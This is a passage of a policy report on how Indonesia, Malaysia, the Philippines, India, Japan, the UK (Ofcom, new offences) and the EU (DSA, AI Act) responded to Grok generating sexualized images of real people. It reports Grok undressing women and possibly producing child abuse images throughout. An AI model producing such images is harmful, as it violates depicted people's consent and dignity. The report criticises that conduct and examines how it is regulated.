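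Researchers have also tested whether people can protect photographs of themselves. *BODYBENCH* (2026) evaluates adversarial perturbation, in which people add invisible noise to a photograph before posting it to try to make later edits fail. Earlier evaluations had not tested this against nudification. The benchmark's results show that success on the usual editing tests does not guarantee protection against nudification. Even a method that worked would protect only photographs treated before posting, not those already online or those taken and posted by someone else.

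## Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines: blocking Grok until the company changed it

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok but not X itself. They made restoring access depend on how X and xAI responded.

| Country | Block began | Block ended | Who ordered it | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, with conditions | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Ministerial Regulation 5/2020 |
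| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012, Anti-Child Pornography Act 2009 |

### What led to the blocks

Malaysia's regulator, MCMC, first sent X Corp. and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, according to TechNode Global (2026), which closely reported the regulator's statement. X Corp. replied on 7 and 9 January, relying mainly on the tools that let users report posts. MCMC found this insufficient because it did not address the risks in Grok's design.

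That objection was sound, because such reports often depend on the depicted person finding the picture. MCMC had recorded only 17 complaints about Grok by 22 January, including one it had filed itself, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). Waiting for large numbers of depicted people to come forward might have taken a long time. On 13 January, MCMC also said it would take legal action against both companies, according to *Grok AI issue* (2026).

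Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, justified the block mainly on grounds of consent, calling sexual fakes made without it a grave breach of people's rights and dignity and a threat to their security (Indra, 2026, *Indonesia temporarily bans Grok amid efforts to bolster child protection*). Her ministry had also found that Grok lacked safeguards (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The ministry cited Article 9 of a 2020 regulation on private online services as its legal basis (Indonesia Window, 2026, *Indonesian government suspends access to Grok App*). ANTARA (2026), the state news agency, describes the regulation's powers as broad, allowing the government to restrict a platform that fails to moderate "prohibited content" or to coordinate with the state on safety.

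The Philippines acted two days after X announced its worldwide restrictions. The DICT called its block a proactive measure and said Grok had violated the two laws it cited, according to The Manila Times' *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* (2026). Mitra (2026) reports in *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* that the telecoms regulator cut access within 24 hours of the request.

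### What the blocks covered

Most of the abuse had come from Grok's public account on X, which is hard to block nationally. An internet provider can block Grok's website, but it can't block one account on X without blocking all of X.

MCMC told Malaysian providers to block Grok's website and mobile app. An AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur who sent Grok requests that day got no response. In Indonesia, Indra found that image requests no longer worked on X or in the standalone app, though the Grok chat inside X was still available. The block may not have been the only reason, because X had limited the public account's image features to paying subscribers the day before. Image requests to that account from non-subscribers in Jakarta would have failed anyway.

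Reports from the Philippines conflict on whether Grok still worked on X. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) states that providers had blocked the Grok website by the afternoon of 16 January and that Grok was still available on X. It also states that users of X's mobile app got a connection error when they tried the chatbot.

Determined users could probably get around the blocks easily. The Manila Times reported that people in Malaysia and Indonesia might still reach Grok inside X with common tools for avoiding national blocks. The blocks are more likely to have deterred casual users, because many of the people who joined in around the new year only had to copy a one-line request, and some of them would not have bothered with a workaround.

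Like X's geoblock, a national block also gave an Indonesian woman no protection from a user abroad.

### What the company promised, and who checked

X approached the Philippine government on the day of the block, offering corrective measures. The DICT said it expected "concrete, enforceable actions, not just assurances". Users had lost access that afternoon, but Inquirer's *Firm behind chatbot Grok reaches out to DICT amid possible ban* (2026) still described the block as under consideration that evening.

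Three days later, the DICT accepted xAI's fixes without saying what they were, according to Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026). The same day, the DICT's office told reporters it was about to meet xAI "to finalize the ban", and an undersecretary said the ban could end once safeguards were in place.

Reports also differ on what xAI promised. The Philippine cybercrime centre said xAI had told it that the platform "will no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, that would end all photo editing. Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges* describes a narrower pledge to remove certain manipulation features from Grok for the Philippine market. It also quotes the DICT's secretary,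 Henry Aguda, telling xAI that "if you protect the Philippines, we'll unblock that". He said the company could then use his country as a reference elsewhere, an offer that gives a government a reason to declare the problem solved.

After access returned, the DICT said that xAI had set tighter limits on requests involving real people and was moderating content more strictly. It is unclear whether anyone tested these measures before the government lifted the block. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the block was lifted after a technical assessment by several agencies. But Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) places that assessment before the block, in which case it can't have covered the fixes.

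Malaysia issued further guidance on 16 January that required comprehensive moderation and security measures. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, met X's representatives on 21 January and told Parliament the next day that Grok "can no longer be misused to generate sexually explicit or obscene images and videos". MCMC lifted the restriction on 23 January after X confirmed that the measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). In The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, the commission says it relied on "clarifications and initial confirmations" and would keep monitoring.

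Malaysia therefore seems to have relied on X's assurances. Within five days of Malaysia lifting its block, CBS and Reuters journalists were still getting Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people. They tested from other countries, which doesn't prove that the minister was wrong about Malaysia. But CBS got the same result in all three locations it tried, so Grok probably wasn't much stricter in Malaysia.

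Indonesia kept its block in place the longest. On 26 January, twelve days after X's announcement, Hafid told a parliamentary commission that Grok was still under evaluation and would stay blocked until the government was certain it complied, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). Her ministry began restoring access on 1 February, after X Corp. sent her a letter. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* lists the letter's contents: stronger technical safeguards, restricted access to certain features, tighter policies and enforcement, and procedures for responding to incidents.

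As reported, these headings are so broad that a regulator would struggle to say when X had broken one. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of online supervision, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and threatened to block Grok again if he found violations. The ministry also promised to test X's measures continuously, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. On paper, that is a better arrangement than Malaysia's, but press coverage of the decision includes no test results.

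None of the three governments is reported to have blocked Grok again. The images WIRED found on Grok's website in June gave them some reason to re-examine it, although Grok may have made those images before the company made its promises.

### India and Japan

India used its rules for intermediaries, which are companies that carry other people's posts. These companies keep their legal protection for those posts only if they take certain precautions, so the government can threaten to remove that protection instead of blocking a service. The IT ministry sent a notice demanding that X and xAI remove obscene content and tighten their safeguards. X replied that it was already obeying the country's rules, a senior official said in *X tells IT Ministry it is 'in compliance' with Indian law* (2026). The ministry found the reply inadequate and asked what steps X had taken.

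By 11 January, unnamed government sources were saying that X had accepted its mistake and would obey Indian law. *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026) reports that about 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked and that X had reportedly also banned accounts. This account of X's admission comes from officials who would have liked to present its response as a victory.

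The removals were small relative to the scale of the abuse, at about one item for every 850 sexualized images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's worldwide estimate. Many of those images, however, will have had no connection with India. The officials also did not describe any specific commitment from X on safeguards.

Japan had less legal power to pressure X. On 9 January its Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and gave them written questions. The office could then issue guidance under Japan's AI law, Bernama reported, but that law relies on voluntary cooperation and has no penalties. A week later X had not replied. The minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said that Japan would examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing improved, according to The Star's *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate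 images* (2026).

X answered Malaysia's second notice within a day and approached the Philippines on the day of the block. X seems to have taken governments more seriously when they could penalise it. But people in Japan benefited from the January change without having to wait for a reply. Bernama's *Irish AI Minister Voices Concerns About X's Grok Tool* (2026) reports that X told Ireland's AI minister it had stopped Grok from removing or reducing people's clothing "worldwide".

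### Whether blocking worked

X announced its main restrictions on 14 January, four days after Indonesia blocked Grok and three days after Malaysia did. The blocks may have prompted the change, but the timing also fits other explanations. Ofcom had opened a formal investigation on 12 January, British ministers were talking about a ban, and Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) linked the change to widespread criticism without singling out any government.

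The blocks can't explain the whole change. If the companies' account is right, xAI first stopped the public account from answering such requests on 8 January, two days before any of the three countries blocked Grok. By then X had received notices from Malaysia and India and a letter from Ofcom. The Philippines blocked Grok after the announcement, so its block can't have caused the change.

The best evidence that a block made some difference comes from Malaysia. Before the block, X pointed to its reporting tools. Afterwards, X's representatives met the minister and told him that it had installed preventive measures. This evidence is limited, because X had introduced its worldwide restrictions between the block and the meeting, so it could offer Malaysia something it had already done.

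The blocks probably won the governments meetings and written commitments that they would otherwise have struggled to get. Showing that the blocks also changed the software would require finding a feature that xAI altered only in the countries that blocked Grok. The promised Philippine version of Grok would be a good candidate, but nobody has published a test comparing it with the version used elsewhere.

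### The free-expression objection

Blocking Grok to stop sexualized images also cut off its lawful uses. For twelve days, Malaysians could not use its website or app without a workaround, even to ask a question or draw a landscape. The blocking powers are a more lasting worry, because a government that can block a service over "prohibited content" can later decide to prohibit other things. In each country a ministry or regulator ordered the block, and news reports mention no court approving it beforehand.

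The governments replied that the measures were temporary and that the company could end them by complying. MCMC called its block "preventive and proportionate", and Aguda said his department supported innovation within the bounds of Philippine law. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), a commentary for a Singapore research institute, defends the three governments against the suspicion that they were enforcing religious morality. Trajano argues that they acted to protect safety and rights and to hold platforms accountable, and points out that other religious societies facing the same harm did not go as far. In her view, the three could move quickly because they had already blocked or restricted platforms over pornography, gambling and illegal sales.

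Her argument fits Indonesia's stated reasons well and Malaysia's less well. MCMC objected to "obscene" and "indecent" images as well as non-consensual ones, and Fahmi spoke of upholding "Malaysian societal values". A rule against obscenity can also cover pictures that leave no depicted person to protect, because the person is invented or agreed to the image. Trajano counts the long record of blocking as useful experience, but anyone worried about censorship will also see it as a warning.

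Blocking is easiest to defend where a government has tried something milder and failed. Malaysia had sent two notices and received two inadequate answers. The Philippines had done less before blocking Grok, and it acted while X was offering to cooperate. But its distrust was justified, because Grok was still fulfilling most of the Reuters reporters' test requests at the time. On that evidence, the government's mistake was restoring access five days later. Blocking only the image features would have restricted much less lawful speech. Intentionally or not, Indonesia came closest to this by leaving the Grok chat inside X open.

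Trajano argues that blocks by single countries can push harmful content into less regulated places, and that people remain unprotected wherever the rules are weakest. She wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to agree on common requirements, including risk assessments, image tools designed for safety, fast removal of content, and talks with regulators before a company enters the market. Requirements that apply before launch would help depicted people most, since they could prevent the images from being made rather than punish the company afterward.

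## The United Kingdom: Ofcom's investigation of X and the gap for chatbots

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok by administrative order, but Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, would have needed a court's approval to do the same. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, two days after Indonesia's block began, and by early December it had announced no provisional or final decision. xAI did change standalone Grok after talking to Ofcom, even though Ofcom had said it could not investigate how that product made images.

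### What the Online Safety Act requires of X

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates the systems that online services use to deal with illegal content. Ofcom examines whether a company took appropriate steps to protect people in the UK. It does not tell platforms which posts to take down, as it stressed when it opened the investigation (Ofcom, 2026). It also named several duties that X may have broken.

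X must assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content on its service, and it must update that assessment before making any significant change. Several changes to Grok may count as significant, from the start of photo editing on its public account to the editing button of December 2025. If X failed to assess a significant change beforehand, it broke this duty whether or not anyone misused the feature. This duty applies earlier than any other in the case, so it has the best chance of preventing harm.

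X must also take appropriate steps to prevent people in the UK from seeing "priority" illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and CSAM. X must remove illegal content swiftly once it knows about it. In its codes of practice, Ofcom suggests ways to comply, such as employing enough trained moderators.

Finally, X must give people a way to report illegal content and run a complaints procedure. Solicitors Journal's *Cyberflashing as Priority Illegal Content* places these duties in sections 20 and 21 of the Act. The reporting duty extends to "affected persons", including people who appear in the content but don't use the service. A woman without an X account must therefore be able to report a picture of herself.

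In most other respects, the Act protects viewers. Ofcom has to decide whether X protected people in the UK from seeing illegal images, and a woman depicted in one benefits because fewer people see it. The Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see, so X could comply while leaving her image visible to everyone outside the UK.

Ofcom can require a company to take specific steps and can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order advertisers or payment providers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. The court may agree only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. This requirement partly addresses the free-expression objection to the blocks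 in Asia, but it also makes a British block much slower.

### From first contact to the October update

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting its UK users. X met the deadline, and xAI also replied that Friday. Ofcom opened its formal investigation of X on Monday 12 January. On 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions on the Grok account, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" and said that the investigation would continue. Ofcom's director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, had promised to treat the case as "a matter of the highest priority".

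Politicians were pressing harder in public. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had refused to rule out a ban on X, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the government would support Ofcom if it decided to seek a block. In response, Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US Congress, threatened to propose sanctions against Starmer and the UK if they banned X. Neither threat was easy to carry out, because the Act left the decision on a block to Ofcom and a court, and Luna would have needed her colleagues' votes. No public evidence shows whether Luna's threat influenced Ofcom.

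In its update of 14 October, Ofcom said that it had used its formal powers to gather extensive information and would now determine whether X had complied. The issues it had examined included how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content, and how X made moderation decisions after reports. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional view. X can then respond before Ofcom makes a final decision and imposes any fine.

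Ofcom had also found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes reach pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom limited the rest of the investigation to illegal content, reporting and complaints. The fix, a result of the investigation, protects children who use X from seeing pornography but doesn't help the people in Grok's pictures.

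The three issues Ofcom listed mostly concern X as the platform where illegal images appeared. A finding about risk assessment would bear most directly on Grok's design, since X could hardly have assessed the risk properly without considering the images Grok would generate. Ofcom has reason to look closely at this, because X Corp. was late in adding Grok Imagine to the privacy assessment it gave the Canadian regulator. But UK law requires a different document, which X may have prepared on time.

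X did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the update, according to CNA. By early December, Ofcom had announced no further step in the case.

On 30 October, the Divisional Court dismissed challenges by X, TikTok, Meta and WhatsApp to Ofcom's demands for information, according to The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). The article does not connect these demands to the Grok investigation, but the judgment should make it harder for any platform to delay Ofcom by disputing what it needs to know. The court will ask only whether Ofcom was rational in deciding what it needed, and a company that calls a demand too burdensome must prove how much extra work it creates.

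### Why standalone Grok fell outside the investigation

The *Online Safety Act 2023* applies mainly to search services and to "user-to-user" services, where one user may encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared. X is a user-to-user service, and the Grok account posted its pictures in public threads there. xAI has compared this account to an ordinary user account, which is awkward for X in Britain because the Act covers posts from user accounts.

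Standalone Grok normally shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* sets out three conditions which, as Ofcom has confirmed, together leave a chatbot outside the Act:

- Users can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another.
- The chatbot doesn't search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
- It doesn't generate pornographic content.

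A user could therefore make a sexualized picture in an xAI product that Ofcom couldn't investigate and then post it on X. The Act let Ofcom pursue X for showing the picture, but gave it no clear way to pursue xAI for making it.

Standalone Grok may no longer meet all three conditions. Grok Imagine had a "spicy" mode, and other people could open the public links that WIRED examined in June. Ofcom wrote in October that it was still discussing with xAI how the Act applies more widely to standalone Grok, so its January position may not be final.

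Ofcom's October update describes two sets of changes that xAI made to standalone Grok after discussions with Ofcom. In January, xAI introduced restrictions to stop people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing attire, such as bikinis. Later it stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with Grok's image generator. It also stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from holding sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

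Of these, the January restriction would help depicted people most. But CBS and Reuters tests late that month, both run partly in Britain, cast doubt on how well it worked. Ofcom reported what xAI had put in place but did not mention testing the restriction. The filter may have improved by June, when WIRED published a more favourable report.

The later changes were meant to keep pornography away from children in the UK. They should also prevent users there from making explicit pictures of other people, but like X's geoblock, they don't restrict users abroad.

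### New offences for users and toolmakers

Since January the law has also changed outside Ofcom's investigation, at different speeds.

| Measure | Who is liable | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offences of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | The user | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Offence of making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images | The toolmaker or supplier | In force since 29 June 2026 |
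| Offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child sexual abuse images | The toolmaker, owner or supplier | Passed in April 2026, not yet in force in July |
| Illegal-content duties for chatbots outside the Online Safety Act | The chatbot company | Ministers can impose them by regulation but apparently had not done so by October |

Sharing non-consensual intimate images was already a crime when the abuse on X surged. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* had also made it a crime to create or request them, but those offences had not yet taken effect. They came into force 25 days after Ofcom opened its investigation and don't apply to images that users made earlier, including the whole wave around the new year.

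A person commits the creation offence by intentionally making a fake intimate image of an adult who does not consent, without reasonably believing that she does. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that he wanted to humiliate her or had a sexual motive. An edited photograph counts only if it shows something intimate, as defined in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, that the original did not. A court may therefore have to decide whether a particular bikini picture qualifies.

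Asking for such an image can be an offence even if nobody makes it. But the law refers to requests that a user directs or makes available to "persons", which probably fits a public post better than a private instruction to a chatbot. If a private instruction does produce an image, it is easier to prosecute the user for creating the image than for requesting it.

Only magistrates' courts can try these offences in England and Wales, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The maximum prison sentence is six months, or 51 weeks once a delayed sentencing reform takes effect. Prosecutors can bring a case up to three years after the offence, provided they do so within six months of having enough evidence. This helps a woman who discovers a picture long after someone made it, but the police must still find each user, who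 may be anonymous or abroad.

The offence aimed at toolmakers could put more pressure on companies. The government announced a ban on nudification apps after two parliamentary committees raised concerns, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing", which can be a program or a service, for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A director or manager who consents to or connives in a company's offence is also guilty.

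The section's test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the company made or supplied the tool to create such images. The section doesn't say that this must be the tool's only purpose. A prosecutor in a case against xAI could point to Grok's "spicy" mode and to the months in which plain requests to undress women succeeded. xAI could reply that people use Grok for countless other things and that a reasonable person wouldn't think it supplied Grok for this one. A court might well accept that argument from the maker of a general photo editor who had no warning of the abuse, but it would be less persuasive from a company that had known about the abuse for months and left the feature unchanged.

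The Act also provides a defence for a company that can prove it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its tool from creating such images without consent. This makes the offence workable for multi-purpose systems, because the developer of an ordinary image editor can protect itself with good safeguards. It also puts the burden of proof on the company. Otherwise, the depicted person would have to show what the company should have done. The Act doesn't list the steps, but a court could compare a tool with its rivals. Rivals refused such blunt requests in the Reuters test, so a company would find it difficult to argue that refusing them was unreasonable.

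The offence can therefore cover multi-purpose systems, at least in principle. Whether it covers Grok depends on how courts read "for use as" and on what xAI has done since 29 June, since the offence doesn't apply to earlier conduct. Jurisdiction may also be a problem. The section extends to UK companies acting abroad, but to convict an American company, prosecutors would probably have to show that it supplied the tool in England and Wales. The Home Office didn't publish its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October.

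Section 99 covers only images that appear to show adults. A separate section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, covers tools for making child sexual abuse images and also punishes people who possess such a tool. This new offence for toolmakers concerns the most serious images but was slower to take effect than the one in section 99.

### Bringing chatbots under the Act

On 16 February 2026, Starmer promised to close the gap that had kept standalone chatbots outside the Act. Ziady reported for CNN that the plan was to amend the Crime and Policing Bill to make chatbot companies protect users from illegal content or face fines and other penalties.

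The Act that became law on 29 April was less definite. It lets ministers change the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) therefore described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope". According to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, the amendment would let ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act for this purpose. That is a great deal of government discretion over a law on speech.

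Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, objected that the power was broad but lacked substance. In the debate of 18 March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she pointed out that the amendment didn't define a chatbot. She also said that a child entrapped by one had nowhere to go for help, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints. A woman whom a chatbot has undressed in an image is in much the same position with Ofcom. She can hope for a result from the Information Commissioner's separate investigation of Grok, or sue, as the MP Jess Asato has done.

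Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons, by contrast, expected that chatbots would need tailored rules and was concerned that these would further complicate an Act he already considered too prescriptive. Some tailoring seems unavoidable because the existing duties suit public posts. A duty to remove a picture after a report achieves little when only the user who made it can see it. For a private chatbot, the important safeguard is refusing to make such pictures, so regulations that simply extended the existing duties could leave the people depicted with little protection.

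On the day Kidron spoke, the Lords voted to criminalise developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. RPC expected the government to oppose this in the House of Commons because the government wanted to deal with chatbots through regulation. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* nevertheless describes the final Act as containing such an offence. Given the government's stated preference, that description needs checking against the Act.

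The regulatory gap is probably less fully closed than official statements suggest. On 2 December, the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) listed "closing loopholes on unregulated chatbots" among the actions the government had already taken. This seems to refer to the new power, but ministers still have to use it to make regulations, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, and Ofcom's October update mentions none. The government has also changed since Starmer's promise. In September, Lisa Nandy, now the minister responsible, committed to a wider package of online safety measures within twelve months, which could cover more products and services, according to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026).

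Rules on removing images have moved faster. The Crime and Policing Act requires companies to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and to prevent people from uploading them again. Ofcom has strengthened its codes to require hash-matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. In September it warned companies that they had weeks left to prepare. These rules can spare a woman from having to report the same picture repeatedly. But hash-matching, like X's older checks for known CSAM, can't catch a newly generated picture the first time it appears.

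### Quick changes and a slow investigation

X announced its main restrictions nine days after Ofcom's first contact, and xAI also restricted a product that Ofcom had no clear power to investigate. Ofcom can fairly claim that talking to the companies produced results faster than a formal decision could have, since a contested fine would not have helped the women whom people were using Grok to undress in images that week.

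Ofcom's role in this is less clear, because the companies say they had already begun work and other governments were also pressing them. Ofcom also held its discussions while X faced the threat of a large fine and, later, while Parliament was preparing to extend the Act. The changes to standalone Grok, especially those that apply only to UK users, are better evidence of Ofcom's influence than the January changes on X. But these later changes mainly protect children from pornography, and the one that would protect the people depicted did not work reliably in January.

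Critics of Ofcom can point out that it has made no finding in eleven months in a case it had called its highest priority. In the meantime, it has fined smaller companies. In September it fined the pornography provider Xgroovy £730,000, according to Mondaq's *UK Online Safety Update*. Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* then reported fines of £875,000 against four more providers.

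Those cases were simpler because anyone can see whether a website checks ages. With X, Ofcom has to judge the quality of the company's risk assessment and moderation, and X can afford to challenge its reasoning in court. The Act also requires Ofcom to let X respond before it decides. If Ofcom rushed its decision and a court overturned it, the people depicted would be worse off than if they had waited longer for a decision that held up in court. The length of the investigation is therefore weak evidence that Ofcom is unwilling to punish X.

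The fines also show what the Act makes easy to enforce. By January, Ofcom had already fined an AI nudification site, but for lacking robust age checks. Such a fine may keep children off the site, but it doesn't protect women whose photographs are uploaded there by adults.

The delay does have a drawback, because X has so far paid no penalty under the Act for letting Grok publish sexualized images of real people and restricting it only after the outcry. A company considering a similar feature could reasonably conclude that it can launch first and make changes when Ofcom contacts it. A decision on whether X should have assessed the risk beforehand would clarify what the law expects of other companies. On 6 October, Ofcom opened another investigation on this point, into whether Meta adequately assessed the risks of an Instagram feature before launching it. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Investigation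 Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026) emphasises that this, too, is an investigation and not a finding.

Informal engagement probably helped to change Grok, but the people depicted still rely on xAI's continued cooperation. Ofcom has issued no finding that would oblige X to keep its safeguards. If xAI loosened the limits on bikini pictures in standalone Grok, Ofcom might have to start by asking it to restore them, unless ministers had already used their new power.

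## The European Union: the Digital Services Act case and the ban on nudification systems

Two EU laws apply to images like Grok's. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates X as a platform, much as the Online Safety Act does in Britain. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a DSA case against X on 26 January 2026 and had not decided it by early December. The AI Act regulates the companies that supply AI systems. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, even where no social network is involved. French prosecutors and Ireland's privacy regulator are acting under other laws.

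### What the DSA requires of X

Online platforms in the EU must remove illegal content once they become aware of it. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, must also assess "systemic risks" and take measures to reduce them. Systemic risks are harms that arise from how the whole service works or how people use it. These platforms must report on the risks every year and make an extra assessment before introducing a function that could critically change them.

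The risks in question include not only illegal content but also gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Ofcom's case depends on how X dealt with images that were illegal in Britain, and many bikini pictures may not have been illegal there. The Commission can also ask whether X foresaw that a new function would humiliate women on a large scale, without first deciding whether each picture broke a law.

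Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, argue that X should have made such an assessment before it rolled out photo editing in December 2025. Both work for the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. They think the number of images makes it "more than likely" that X made no good-faith assessment. The images alone don't prove this, because a company can assess a risk honestly and still underestimate it. But the press had been describing this abuse since May 2025, so a good assessment would have covered it.

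### The Commission's case against X

The Commission sent X a request for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Some of the questions concerned antisemitic posts that the Grok account had made earlier that year. Press accounts of the request don't mention sexualized images. Still, three months before X added the editing button to its website, it knew that the Commission regarded Grok as a matter for the DSA. The Commission later ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, which protects evidence but implies no finding.

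On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. It named the spread of illegal content, including manipulated sexually explicit images and possible CSAM, as well as gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised". It would also examine whether X had sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions.

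At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation of X to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. The extension concerns which posts people see and has little to do with how Grok edits photographs.

By then X had restricted image requests made to the public account to paying subscribers and had announced its broader restrictions. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the subscriber limit changed nothing, because child abuse material was not a premium privilege, according to the Cypriot report *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* from Sigmalive.

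If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The calculation can include a parent company's turnover, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explained for TikTok and its owner ByteDance in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The Commission can accept binding commitments from X instead of fining it.

The Commission may impose interim measures before it reaches a final decision "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service", according to the press release reproduced by Advanced Television (2026). That condition helps X, which had announced its main restrictions twelve days earlier and had greatly reduced such images on the public account. The Reuters tests later that week gave the Commission some reason to doubt the restrictions, but there is no report that it has imposed interim measures.

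The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* attributes X's €120 million fine of December 2025 to breaches in advertising transparency, researchers' access to data, and platform design. The fine was unrelated to Grok's images, but it gives an idea of the Commission's pace because it came two years after the Commission opened the case.

By that standard, a little over ten months without a decision on Grok is not unusual. The Commission has continued to enforce the DSA against other large platforms. In November 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's recommendations broke the law (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It had not announced a provisional finding on Grok by early December.

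### What X's own risk reports left out

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) compared X's annual risk reports with how Grok fits into the platform. She found that none of the three reports X has produced so far mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a system related to it. In both cases X should have assessed it, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product from another company. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't leave out integrated products at will. Without such a rule, a platform could omit its riskiest product and still file a report that looks complete.

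The omission is less serious in the earliest report, which could hardly have covered this risk because the DSA's risk duties first applied to X in 2023 and Grok made no pictures until August 2024. The annual reports don't show whether X prepared a separate assessment for one of Grok's functions. The Commission is investigating that point and can demand the documents.

Vergnolle also found that one of the reports described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because X considered its controls sufficient. But X reportedly relied mainly on matching uploads against known images, so the rating needed revising once Grok could make new ones. xAI similarly rated sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk in the privacy assessment it gave the Canadian regulator.

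On the protection of minors, X's reports dealt mostly with age checks and minors' access to the platform. These measures do not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

Vergnolle's full study is forthcoming, but she offers it to readers on request. Her article summarises the study and doesn't detail how she classified Grok's variants. It also describes the 23,000 images counted by the Center for Countering Digital Hate as CSAM, but the count can't establish that they are. Her findings about X's reports don't depend on that number.

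She warns that European regulators face "intense pressure from the US administration" to scale back enforcement of the DSA, though she doesn't show that the pressure has delayed the Grok case. She also argues that if the Commission can't act where CSAM is involved, few will expect it to act on disinformation or addictive design, where the law is much less clear.

### How the ban became law

The ban on nudification systems became law as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The Commission had proposed the package on 19 November 2025, about a month before the wave of images on X.

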